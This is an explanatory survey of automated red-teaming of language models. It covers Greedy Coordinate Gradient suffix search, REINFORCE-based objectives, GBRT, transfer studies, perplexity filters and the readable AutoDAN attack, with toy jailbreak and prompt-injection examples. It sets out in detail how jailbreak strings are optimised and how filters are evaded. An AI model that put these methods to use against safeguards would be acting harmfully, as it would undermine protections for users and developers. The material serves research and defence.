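# Reinforcement-learning and gradient-based adversaries for red-teaming language models: scalability, interpretability and rigidity

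## What automated adversaries are and what is said for and against them

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail, so that its developers can measure or fix the failures. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, red-team them before release. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company's earliest efforts were mostly manual, with people typing prompts and checking the outputs.

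An automated adversary, or attacker, is a program that does the tester's job. It produces inputs for the model under test, called the target, observes its responses, and uses them to produce better inputs. A target that is being trained to resist attacks is called a defender.

Gradient-based attackers compute from the target model's internals which changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail. Reinforcement-learning attackers are language models that learn by trial and error to write inputs that make the target fail.

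### Why human testers are not enough

Red teams use automation partly because there is too much to test by hand. Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of products, together with new abilities such as handling images and operating other software, made fully manual testing impractical. Human testing is also slow and expensive, and testers have to read a lot of unpleasant material. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) adds that as models grow more capable, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Automation does not obviously help with this, because Bullwinkel's team found that language models grade simple things like hate speech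 well enough but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

Developers also need attacks to train models to resist them, and a model trained on only a small, fixed collection can learn to resist those attacks and little else. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announces an automated attacker of that name, says a main reason for automating is that human exercises produce good examples, but too few and with too little variety for training.

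Nobody in this literature proposes removing people from red-teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to decide which risks matter, design attacks that span several parts of a product, and define kinds of harm that no benchmark yet covers.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a company trains a homework helper never to swear, a pupil might get it to swear by asking it to write dialogue for a pirate who has just hurt his foot.

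In a prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides an instruction in material that the model will read. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a soup recipe on it, and the page's author has added a line telling any AI model to finish its answer with a poem about turnips. The assistant follows the instruction and adds the poem to its summary. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a more harmful version, in which a scammer's email causes an assistant that summarises the inbox to show its user a malicious link.

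The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces many such weaknesses to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Databases have had a similar flaw for decades, which lets an attacker type a command into a form that expects a name. NIST and others call prompt injection "direct" when a user tries to override the developer's instructions in the chat itself, and "indirect" when the injected instructions come from outside content that the model reads.

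### The loop that every attacker runs

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compare attack families on twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* and point out that very different attackers share one procedure. The attacker proposes one or more candidate inputs and runs the target on them. The results are scored, and the attacker keeps the promising candidates, updates whatever generates the next batch, and repeats the process.

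The families differ mostly in how they propose and update:

- A gradient-based attacker computes how the score would change with each token of the input (a token is a word or a piece of one) and swaps tokens accordingly.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker samples whole inputs from a language model, then adjusts that model's weights so that high-scoring inputs become more likely.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of inputs and mutates or recombines the best of them, often with a language model writing the mutations.
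- A human tester reads the reply, thinks about it and tries something else.

Gradient and evolutionary searches typically produce a string or a pool of strings, whereas reinforcement learning produces a trained attacker that can write attacks for new goals. Much of the hope for cheap red-teaming at scale comes from this ability.

The attacks someone can run depend on their access to the target model. A white-box attacker sees the model's weights and can compute gradients through them. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish targets that reveal the probabilities behind their words from those that reveal only the words. Most commercial systems don't give outsiders access to the weights, so a gradient-based attacker has to optimise a string on a model whose weights are available and rely on transfer, meaning that the string also works on the target. Reinforcement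 learning needs only a score, so it can run against a black box.

### Counting successes

A judge decides whether an attack worked. The judge may be a person, a program that searches the reply for refusal phrases, or another language model with a marking scheme. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases the judge records as successes.

The share of which cases, though? Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that despite its name the usual figure is a share of goals and not of attacks. A goal is one thing the attacker wants the target to do, and the attacker may get a single try at it or several hundred. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

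1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 5%, the chance that every try fails is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the attacker has about a 40% chance of reaching the goal in ten tries.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 60% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 94% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

The attacker is no better at the right-hand end of a row than at the left. This sounds too obvious to trip anyone up, but it does. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and a well-known gradient attack scored 31%. The winning method had the pick of 392 replies per goal and the gradient attack had one. They also put 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an openly available model from Meta, fifty times each with the randomness turned up and no attack whatever. By their count 83% of the requests got through at least once.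 (Many of the 160 were fairly innocuous, and the study that compiled them had reported 31% on a single try.)

The formula assumes independent attempts, so it does not hold for an attacker that repeats itself. A trick that always works on 5% of goals and never on the rest has a single-attempt success rate of 5%, the same as in the table's bottom row, but its cumulative rate is still 5% after ninety attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that near-duplicates, independent samples and adaptive attacks all produce different curves. It recommends reporting both per-attempt and cumulative rates, along with some control on variety.

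Reports often give only one of the two figures, and the definition can change even within a single project. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind OpenAI's attacker, plots the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded, whereas a chart in the company's announcement averages over all attempts. A standard goal-level ASR also does not measure effort, since a success on the first query counts the same as one on the last query in the budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes discounting each success by the number of extra steps it took.

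The choice of judge can matter more than any of this. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translates the replies back. The attack's success rate was 96.0% under a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% under a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The team read one target's 50 final replies and found that 31 translated the request instead of answering it, so the phrase-matching judge was counting non-answers as successes on this attack.

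Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. Let α be the true attack success rate (ASR), t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures it wrongly passes. The expected measured ASR is then tα + f(1 − α). Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two targets. If the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly passes 30% of failures on the first target, it reports an ASR of 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly passes 16% on the second, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both targets, but the second looks safer because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect a similar bias in favour of attacks that use nonsense strings, which may provoke rambling replies that judges mistake for compliance.

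### The charge against automation

Critics usually say that automated adversaries scale well but produce results that are hard to interpret and seldom new or suited to the situation at hand. OpenAI, which builds such adversaries, wrote in 2024 that automated methods easily generate attacks in bulk but often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that do not work.

Wallace and colleagues say that methods which optimise adversarial suffixes (strings of tokens appended to a request) often need white-box access and many queries, and transfer poorly to new models or settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple hand-made techniques often work at least as well as gradient methods. Nasr and colleagues say human testers have an advantage where defences change or depend on context. But by July 2026 OpenAI was reporting that GPT-Red had outperformed human testers and found a new class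 of attack, so the 2024 verdict may be out of date.

As it stands the charge is too loose to test, because each of its main words covers several different claims.

**Scale** can mean the number of attempts, the amount of computing, or the range of targets, and an attack can be large in one sense but small in another. Nasr and colleagues report that a standard gradient search takes 500 steps with 512 queries at each, about 256,000 in all, to optimise one suffix of twenty tokens. All of those attempts may cover a single target. For computing, the question is whether using more of it produces a stronger attacker or just more output of the same quality. For range, it is how many models, goals and products one attacker can handle before somebody has to restart the search.

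**Interpretability** can mean that a person can read an attack and see what it asks for, or that someone can explain why it works. The pirate request is readable, but reading it does not explain why the homework helper complied after refusing a blunt request to swear. Conversely, a researcher might explain an unreadable string of gibberish by tracing what it does inside the target. People can spot and filter a readable attack, but a developer who wants to repair the underlying weakness needs the explanation. Human-written attacks can also lack an explanation. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they have little insight into why a given prompt draws out harmful content, and they do not limit this to machine-written prompts.

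**Rigidity**, where an attacker repeats one technique whatever the goal, is the hardest of the three to assess. Testing for it requires separating the technique, the idea that makes an attack work, from its wording. If a foul-mouthed parrot replaces the pirate, the wording is new, but the technique is still to put the swearing into a character's mouth. Common measures of variety may miss this. *There are Levels to It* (2025), for instance, measures an attacker's diversity by the average distance between numerical representations of its attacks, and the pirate and parrot attacks could well be some way apart. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the whole distribution of attacks alongside the success rate, since reinforcement learning has a record of narrowing what language models produce.

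An attacker may also ignore context, planting the same text in a recipe as in a bank statement. A tester can check for this by changing the user's task or the earlier conversation and seeing whether the attack changes with it and still works. Results in *There are Levels to It* give some reason to worry. X-Teaming, an earlier attacker, scored 50.5% in "myopic" tests and 41.0% in context-aware dialogue. In a second, harder comparison, its rate fell from 10.0% to 2.0%.

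Finally, an attacker may fail to transfer, which developers can test by running it on models and tasks not used in its training. An attacker that transfers may still be repetitive. If it had a single trick that defeated every model, it would pass the transfer test, and finding the trick would help developers. But once they had fixed that weakness, the attacker would reveal no others until someone retrained it.

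## Greedy Coordinate Gradient: searching for attack strings with the model's own gradients

Researchers first used gradients to attack image classifiers. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can calculate how the classifier's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then adjust all the pixels at once in the most damaging direction. Text is harder to attack this way because the attacker has to replace whole tokens. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it is a poor guide to the effect of replacing one token with another.

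Several teams had tried to attack chatbots with automatic search and reported that it did not work reliably. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, succeeded with an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It adds an adversarial suffix to a request that the target model would normally refuse, then improves the suffix one token at a time. They credit their success to carefully combining components that already existed in similar forms.

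### How the search runs

GCG searches for a string that raises the probability that the target's reply begins with a chosen opening, usually "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. For the homework helper that must not swear, the opening might be "Sure, here is some swearing". The idea is that a model that has begun by agreeing will probably go on to comply.

Zou and colleagues considered aiming at a complete answer, but a request has many possible answers, and a suffix built around one of them would suit only that request. Aiming at the single word "Sure" would give a very high score to a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke, because the model could begin that reply with "Sure" too.

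Let x be the request with the suffix attached, and let t₁, …, t_H be the tokens of the chosen opening. The loss is

L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to start with the opening, and it grows as the opening becomes less likely. A loss of 2.3 means a 10% chance of the opening, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%.

In the standard settings the suffix has 20 tokens, and each step of the search goes like this:

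1. GCG computes the gradient. The model takes in each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. One backward pass through the model gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry, including the zeros.
2. For each position in the suffix, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative derivatives.
3. It picks a position at random and a random token from that position's shortlist, and repeats this until it has 512 candidate suffixes, each one token away from the current suffix.
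4. It runs the target on all 512, computes their actual losses and keeps the candidate with the lowest.

The derivatives estimate how a swap will affect the loss. If gᵢ(v) is the derivative for token v at position i, then replacing token a with token b should change the loss by about gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a). The loss doesn't change linearly between the two tokens, so this estimate can be wrong, and GCG checks it in the fourth step. Suppose the estimated drop in loss is 0.8 for "teapot" and 0.5 for "gravel". When GCG runs the target, "teapot" might turn out to raise the loss and "gravel" to lower it by 0.1, in which case "gravel" remains a candidate. GCG takes the best of the 512 candidates even if all of them are worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one iteration to the next.

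An earlier method called AutoPrompt works almost the same way as GCG, but it picks one position first and tests swaps only there. When Zou and colleagues tried both methods on making Llama-2-7B-Chat produce an exact string, with the same number of model runs per step, GCG succeeded on 57% of strings and AutoPrompt on 3%.

### What a suffix costs

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Each suffix has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and testing all of them at each of 500 steps would take 320 million model runs. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist 5,120 swaps at each step and tests 512 of them. Over 500 steps, this gives the 256,000 runs that Nasr and colleagues counted, plus 500 backward passes.

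That is a lot of work for one string. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compares GCG with PAIR, a black-box attacker in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt for another. PAIR took 34 seconds on average to find a successful jailbreak and cost about three cents in fees, whereas GCG needed specialised hardware and generally far more time and memory. (Robey helped to develop PAIR.)

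Optimising a single suffix for many requests can reduce the computation GCG needs. The search adds up the requests' losses and gradients and chooses the swap that most reduces the total loss. Zou and colleagues found it better to start with one request and add the next only when the current suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The search can also add up losses from several models, which is straightforward if the models divide text into the same tokens.

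With 25 requests and two models, each candidate takes up to 50 runs, and the whole search takes up to 12.8 million. The finished suffix can then be attached to new requests without further searching. Averaged over the 388 requests on which Zou and colleagues tested transfer, 12.8 million runs come to about 33,000 per request, and this average falls with each additional request the suffix works on.

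The suffix kept working on new requests, at least on the model it was optimised for. A suffix optimised on 25 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 88% of those and on 84% of 100 new ones. For Vicuna-7B, another open model, the figures were 100% and 98%. When GCG made a separate suffix for each request to Llama 2, only 56% succeeded. The two tests used different sets of requests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that tailoring a suffix to a single request isn't always an advantage.

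### How far the strings transfer

The result that drew the most attention came from attacking models whose weights Zou and colleagues had never seen. They optimised three suffixes on versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, both open models, then tried them on commercial chatbots. They also joined the three into a fourth, longer suffix.

| Target (2023) | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of the four suffixes |
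|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The right-hand column gives the attacker four tries at each request, and for PaLM 2 each try used the best of eight replies. Even so, a suffix built on small open models worked on more than a third of requests to GPT-4 and nearly half of those to GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, a team member spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, and nearly all of the reworded requests worked.

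Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim of universal transfer on 13 open models. They repeated the GCG procedure with the same combinations of source models, allowing up to 24 hours per suffix, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero. Developers had trained all three with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models whose safety training consisted only of imitating good answers were much easier to break, including Vicuna, the main source model in the 2023 experiments.

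Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Optimising directly on the 13B version raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. Results also varied greatly between runs. The team optimised three suffixes on both versions together, and two of them got no harmful replies from either version. Meade and colleagues did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, but they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, which leaves open whether such suffixes exist.

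More recent results fit this picture. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested GCG strings across five open models, placing each string both before and after the request. Strings from the other four models succeeded 52% to 73% of the time on Vicuna, but never more than 1% of the time on Llama 2. A high transfer rate can therefore depend more on the target than on the attack. Commercial models vary too. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary GCG suffixes from Llama 2 worked on about 45% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that prompt injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

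Running the search for longer does not necessarily help. Zou and colleagues found that success on black-box models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then fell, even though the loss on the source models did not rise again. *AnchorRep* (2026), a defence paper, reports a similar result when suffixes found for one request are tried on others. Suffixes with a final loss of 1.5 or more, which would normally count as failed searches, worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 51.3% for suffixes in general. The best of these high-loss suffixes worked on 93.1%. On Mistral-7B, even ten steps of search produced suffixes that worked on 30% of other requests.

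*AnchorRep* attributes this to overfitting, where a long search exploits details of one request, while a short one finds a cruder suffix that works on many. This is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that transfer correlates with how far a suffix pushes the model's internal state away from refusal. Another possible explanation is that a low loss was never a very good sign of a successful attack.

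### The trouble with a fixed opening

GCG is rigid because it optimizes for the same kind of opening whatever the target and request. The homework helper might write "Sure, here is some swearing:" and follow it with only "Oh, fiddlesticks." The loss would be close to zero even though the attack had failed. The helper might also start by refusing and then swear two sentences later, but the loss would not count that swearing as a success for the suffix.

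Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show a real case of the fiddlesticks problem. GCG found a suffix that gave Google's Gemma 1.1 7B a better than 60% chance of starting with the desired opening, and the model then finished its reply harmlessly. Their remedy is to score what the model actually writes. If R(y) is a judge's score for the harmfulness of reply y, the search looks for the input x with the highest expected score:

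maximise Σ p(y | x) R(y), summed over all possible replies y

Nobody can add up all possible replies, and the search still needs a gradient. REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, solves both problems with an identity. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

∇ Σ p(y | x) R(y) = Σ p(y | x) R(y) ∇ log p(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over replies drawn from the model, so a handful of samples can estimate it. The attacker needs the judge's scores but not its gradients. To make the estimate less noisy, Geisler and colleagues subtract from each reply's score the average score of the other samples. Suppose the homework helper swears in one reply, which scores 0.9, and refuses in three others, which score 0.1 each. The swearing reply gets a weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, and each refusal gets 0.1 − 0.37, or about −0.27. These weights steer the search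 toward token swaps that make the swearing reply more likely and the refusals less likely.

At first, nearly every sampled reply is a refusal, which leaves little to learn from. The method therefore includes the old fixed opening among its samples, along with a random reply, the model's most likely reply and, if the search has already produced one, a harmful reply. In one run, the random reply was harmful at step 7, and the most likely reply was harmful by step 17.

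The new objective, with the rest of GCG unchanged, raised the attack success rate on 200 requests from 35% to 73% for Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% for Llama 2 7B. Against a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breaking, the rate was 2% with ordinary GCG and 23% with the new objective. It reached 50% when the search started from harmful replies that the undefended model had already given, but that figure covers only requests where the attack had succeeded against the undefended model.

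The same judge guided these searches and scored the results, so some of the gain could come from suffixes that score well only with that judge. This probably doesn't explain all of the gain. The team also applied the objective to a different gradient attack, using one judge to guide the search and another to score the results, and success on Gemma 1.1 7B still rose from 54% to 84%. On Llama 2, however, it rose only from 17% to 22%.

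Geisler and colleagues also tried proposing token swaps at random, without the gradient, and using the new objective only to choose among them. This beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. Gradients improved on random swaps when the rest of the method stayed the same, but the gradient of the old objective was good enough as long as the new objective was used to choose among the candidates. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from how the attack scored its candidates. The team suspects that with 512 candidates per step, even a mediocre set of proposals usually contains a good one.

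The objective allows the attack to target whichever harmful reply a given model is most likely to produce. The reply is therefore less rigidly fixed than the technique, which is still to attach a string of optimised tokens to the request.

### Sending gradients through a safety classifier

A year earlier, *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) had dropped the fixed opening in another way. Its method, GBRT, searches without a list of forbidden requests for any prompt that makes the target write something a safety classifier labels unsafe. Because the classifier is also a neural network, GBRT can compute gradients back through the classifier and then through the target to the prompt.

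Gradients cannot pass through a language model's sampling step, because a small change in the probabilities either changes the sampled token completely or does nothing. GBRT therefore uses Gumbel softmax, which replaces each sampled token with a weighted mixture of the entire vocabulary, usually with most of the weight on one token. The mixture changes smoothly, so gradients can pass through it. The prompt starts with equal weight on every token in each of its six slots, and when training ends, GBRT chooses the token with the most weight in each slot.

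Wichers and colleagues compared several versions with their reproduction of a reinforcement-learning (RL) attacker that DeepMind had published in 2022. Each method produced 200 prompts for a small version of LaMDA, a Google language model. A larger classifier, separate from the one used in training, judged the replies. Two team members rated the coherence of 50 prompts from each method. The last column uses self-BLEU, which measures overlapping wording, so a lower figure means more varied prompts.

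| Method | Unique, successful prompts | Coherence (1 to 5) | Overlap between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBRT | 33% | 1.7 | 0.24 |
| GBRT with a penalty for unrealistic text | 86% | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| GBRT, training classifier sees only the reply | 42% | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| GBRT training a model to write the prompts | 20% | 2.9 | 0.24 |
| RL attacker | 11% | 5.0 | 0.35 |

The gradient methods succeeded more often than the RL attacker, whose prompts were much more coherent but repetitive. Doubling the RL attacker's output from 200 prompts to 400 raised the number of distinct successes only from 22 to 24, because nearly all the extra prompts repeated earlier ones. On a version of LaMDA with additional safety training, basic GBRT still succeeded with 18% of its prompts, compared with 1% for the RL attacker.

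The RL attacker took less time per prompt. It trained in about two hours, though on a larger set of chips, and could then generate any number of prompts. Most versions of GBRT start from scratch for each prompt, and at three to five minutes a run, 200 prompts take between 10 and 17 hours. The format probably favored GBRT, because every method was limited to six-token prompts, which left a fluent attacker very little room for a persuasive scenario.

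GBRT also learned to exploit its training classifier, which rated 71% of the basic version's prompts successful, more than twice the share that the independent classifier accepted. Half the prompts from the version with the realism penalty were in German, apparently because the classifier was worse at German and sometimes flagged harmless replies as unsafe. This version's results improved after the team removed German words from the vocabulary. Gradient methods can evidently also end up repeating one trick, since one choice of training settings produced the same antisemitic notation in about half the prompts, while a different choice produced none of it.

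GBRT's prompts were still useful for training a defender. Wichers and colleagues trained LaMDA on 224 of the most effective ones, and basic GBRT's success rate against it fell from 33% to 2%. They did not test whether the model also became more resistant to other kinds of attack.

### What later versions changed

Researchers have produced more than thirty variants of GCG. Most of those from 2025 and 2026 change only one part of the search, so they are useful for working out what limits the method.

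*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the search less greedy by choosing tokens and suffixes at random, with better ones more likely. The search can then occasionally accept a worse suffix and escape a local optimum. On a small Llama model, the attack success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when the judge looked for refusal phrases, but did not clearly change when the judge was GPT-4o, which was stricter.

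Xiao and colleagues got much better results by splitting the 500 steps of a single run across several shorter ones. They ran ten searches of 30 steps each, then continued the four most promising for 50 more steps each. They also changed how the search chooses among suffixes, giving extra weight to the requests that a suffix handles worst. Success on Llama 2, the source model, rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, and average success on seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%. Gemma-7B hardly changed, going from 5.8% to 7.2%. Multiple starts help because a greedy search commits early and spends most of its steps refining whatever it found first, which is also why long runs disappoint.

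The position of the attack string affects its success rate, but not in a consistent direction. When Eddoubi and colleagues optimised strings to go before the request instead of after it, success rose from 45% to 60% on Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 94% to 71% on Mistral-7B. Trying each finished string in both positions sometimes helped a lot. It added 49 percentage points for suffixes optimised on Llama 2 and used on Vicuna, although part of any such gain comes from having a second attempt.

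*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues at Spotify, 2026) speeds up GCG by replacing the backward pass with a linear formula trained to predict the gradient from the model's internal state partway through a forward pass. GCG still computes each candidate's actual loss, so a poor prediction only wastes some candidates. Success rates stayed about the same, and where the attack worked at all, it produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second. The formula needs retraining for each model and type of request.

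It is still unclear whether gradient attacks can keep up with better models. Tan and colleagues found that GCG's success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 62.6% on a model with half a billion parameters to 39.9% on one with a billion and 4.0% on OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-OSS-20B. They attribute the decline to size, but the three models come from different companies with different safety training, and each search covered only about 20,000 candidates instead of the usual 256,000. Ciosek and colleagues found a similar drop between models of similar size. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 49.4% of requests to Qwen2.5-3B, released in 2024, but only 5.0% of requests to Qwen3-4B, released a year later. Training seems at least as likely an explanation as size.

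Better search algorithms have also succeeded against large models. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, designed new versions of GCG. An agent received the code and results of 33 existing methods, wrote a variant, tested it on a fixed computing budget, studied the outcome and repeated the process about 100 times. The agents' best method got GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that checks whether messages are safe, to pass 80% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Against a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, the agents' best method succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. The agents had developed their method on three much smaller, unrelated models.

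The results on the first target again suggest overfitting. On the single request used for development, the best existing method reached a loss of 0.02, while the agents' best method reached 0.13. On new requests, the existing method's loss rose to 0.91 and the agents' to 0.23. Choosing between them by their loss on the development request would have favoured the method that did worse on new requests.

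The agents mostly recombined and retuned parts of published methods. When Opus 4.6 started with only the original GCG and internet access, its best loss in one test was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stuck search moving again.

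## Why gradient-found strings are hard to read and what explains their effect

A typical GCG suffix is a jumble of word fragments, brackets, scraps of code and words from several languages. It may include a few recognisable words, often related to formatting, but as a whole it doesn't mean anything to a person.

### Where the gibberish comes from

GCG's loss rewards a suffix only for making the chosen opening more likely. As *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out, the loss has no term constraining fluency, so it doesn't favor readable suffixes.

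Very few strings are readable. If about 100 tokens could sensibly come next at each point in a sentence, there are 100^20, or 10^40, fluent strings of 20 tokens. About 10^90 strings of that length are possible, so roughly one in 10^50 is fluent.

GCG's search method also makes fluent strings hard to reach. It swaps single tokens, and changing a word early in a sentence can make the rest incoherent. To get from one readable sentence to another, it would usually have to pass through many unreadable ones.

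Gibberish can also score better than ordinary text. Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, took ordinary sentence openings and used GCG to look for nonsense that made a small language model more likely to produce the same continuation. In one case the loss was 11.2 for the real opening and 7.2 for the nonsense. Small changes usually break these nonsense prompts. The comparison is only with the original wording, so another readable opening might have done better still.

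### Perplexity and the filter

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, …, p_n, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Suppose a model gives the words of "Stir the soup slowly" probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. If "gravel" replaces "soup" and the model gives it a probability of 1/80,000, the perplexity rises to 40, even if the other probabilities stay the same.

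Nearly every token in a GCG suffix reads as nonsense. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured an average perplexity of 287,884 for GCG suffixes made on Vicuna-7B, compared with a median of 126 for prompts from real users. Guessing uniformly among Vicuna's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so these suffixes are much less predictable than they would be under random guessing.

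A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold just high enough to let through a standard set of harmful requests without suffixes. On four of five open models the filter caught every GCG prompt, and on the fifth it missed 1%. A second version, which checks ten tokens at a time, caught them all and makes it harder to hide a short burst of gibberish in a long ordinary message.

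The two filters also flagged 6% and 9% of ordinary requests. Jain and colleagues think rejecting that many would be untenable and suggest sending flagged prompts to further checks instead. False alarms happen because perplexity measures how unexpected text is to a language model, and harmless, meaningful text can also be unexpected. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2 and "This film is bad" has one of 237. Adding a d to "good" raises the first sentence's perplexity to 1,045.

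The filter detects unreadable text, so readable attacks can get past it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the filter worked extremely well on an attack that produced unreadable tokens and poorly on one that produced readable text.

### Making gradient attacks readable

An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss. Jain and colleagues tried

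L = (1 − α) L_opening + α L_perplexity

where α sets how much fluency matters. As α rose, the attack's success rate fell below that of the same harmful requests with no suffix at all. At α = 0.1, the highest setting before the attack became useless, almost all suffixes passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the ten-token version.

Jain and colleagues noted that this result depended on the optimisers then available, and they were right to be cautious. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports that the filter perfectly separated ordinary suffixes from natural prompts, but new suffixes optimised against the filter had lower perplexity than the natural prompts.

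Zhu and colleagues explain why simply adding a fluency term works badly. The gradient behind GCG's shortlist takes no account of readability. If the shortlist contains hardly any readable tokens, a fluency term that comes in afterwards has nothing to choose from. Their own method, AutoDAN, writes the suffix from left to right and considers fluency at both stages:

1. For the next position, AutoDAN scores every token in the vocabulary. The score adds the gradient's estimate of how much the token would help the attack to the log probability that the target would itself put that token next. AutoDAN shortlists the 512 best.
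2. It runs the target on each shortlisted token v and computes an exact score, w log p(opening | text so far, v) + log p(v | text so far), where w sets the weight of the attack.
3. It picks a token at random, favouring high scores, and repeats the first two steps until the top choice stops changing, usually after about four rounds. It then fixes the token and moves on to the next position.

The sum in the second step automatically gives the attack term more influence where several next tokens are plausible. After "a bowl of", the words "soup" and "rice" might have probabilities of 5% and 4%. Their logs differ by only 0.2, so a modest difference in the attack term decides between them. After "a bowl of spaghet", the ending "ti" might have a probability of 99% and the next most likely ending 0.01%. Their logs differ by 9.2, so AutoDAN will almost always finish the word.

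The table compares suffixes optimised on 25 requests to Vicuna-7B and tested on 25 new ones. The filter flagged 10% of ordinary user prompts at its threshold of 884.

| Method | Success without filter | Success with filter | Perplexity of suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96.4% | 0% | 287,884 |
| GCG with a fluency term | 86.9% | 21.1% | 1,143 |
| AutoDAN | 88.0% | 88.0% | 12 |

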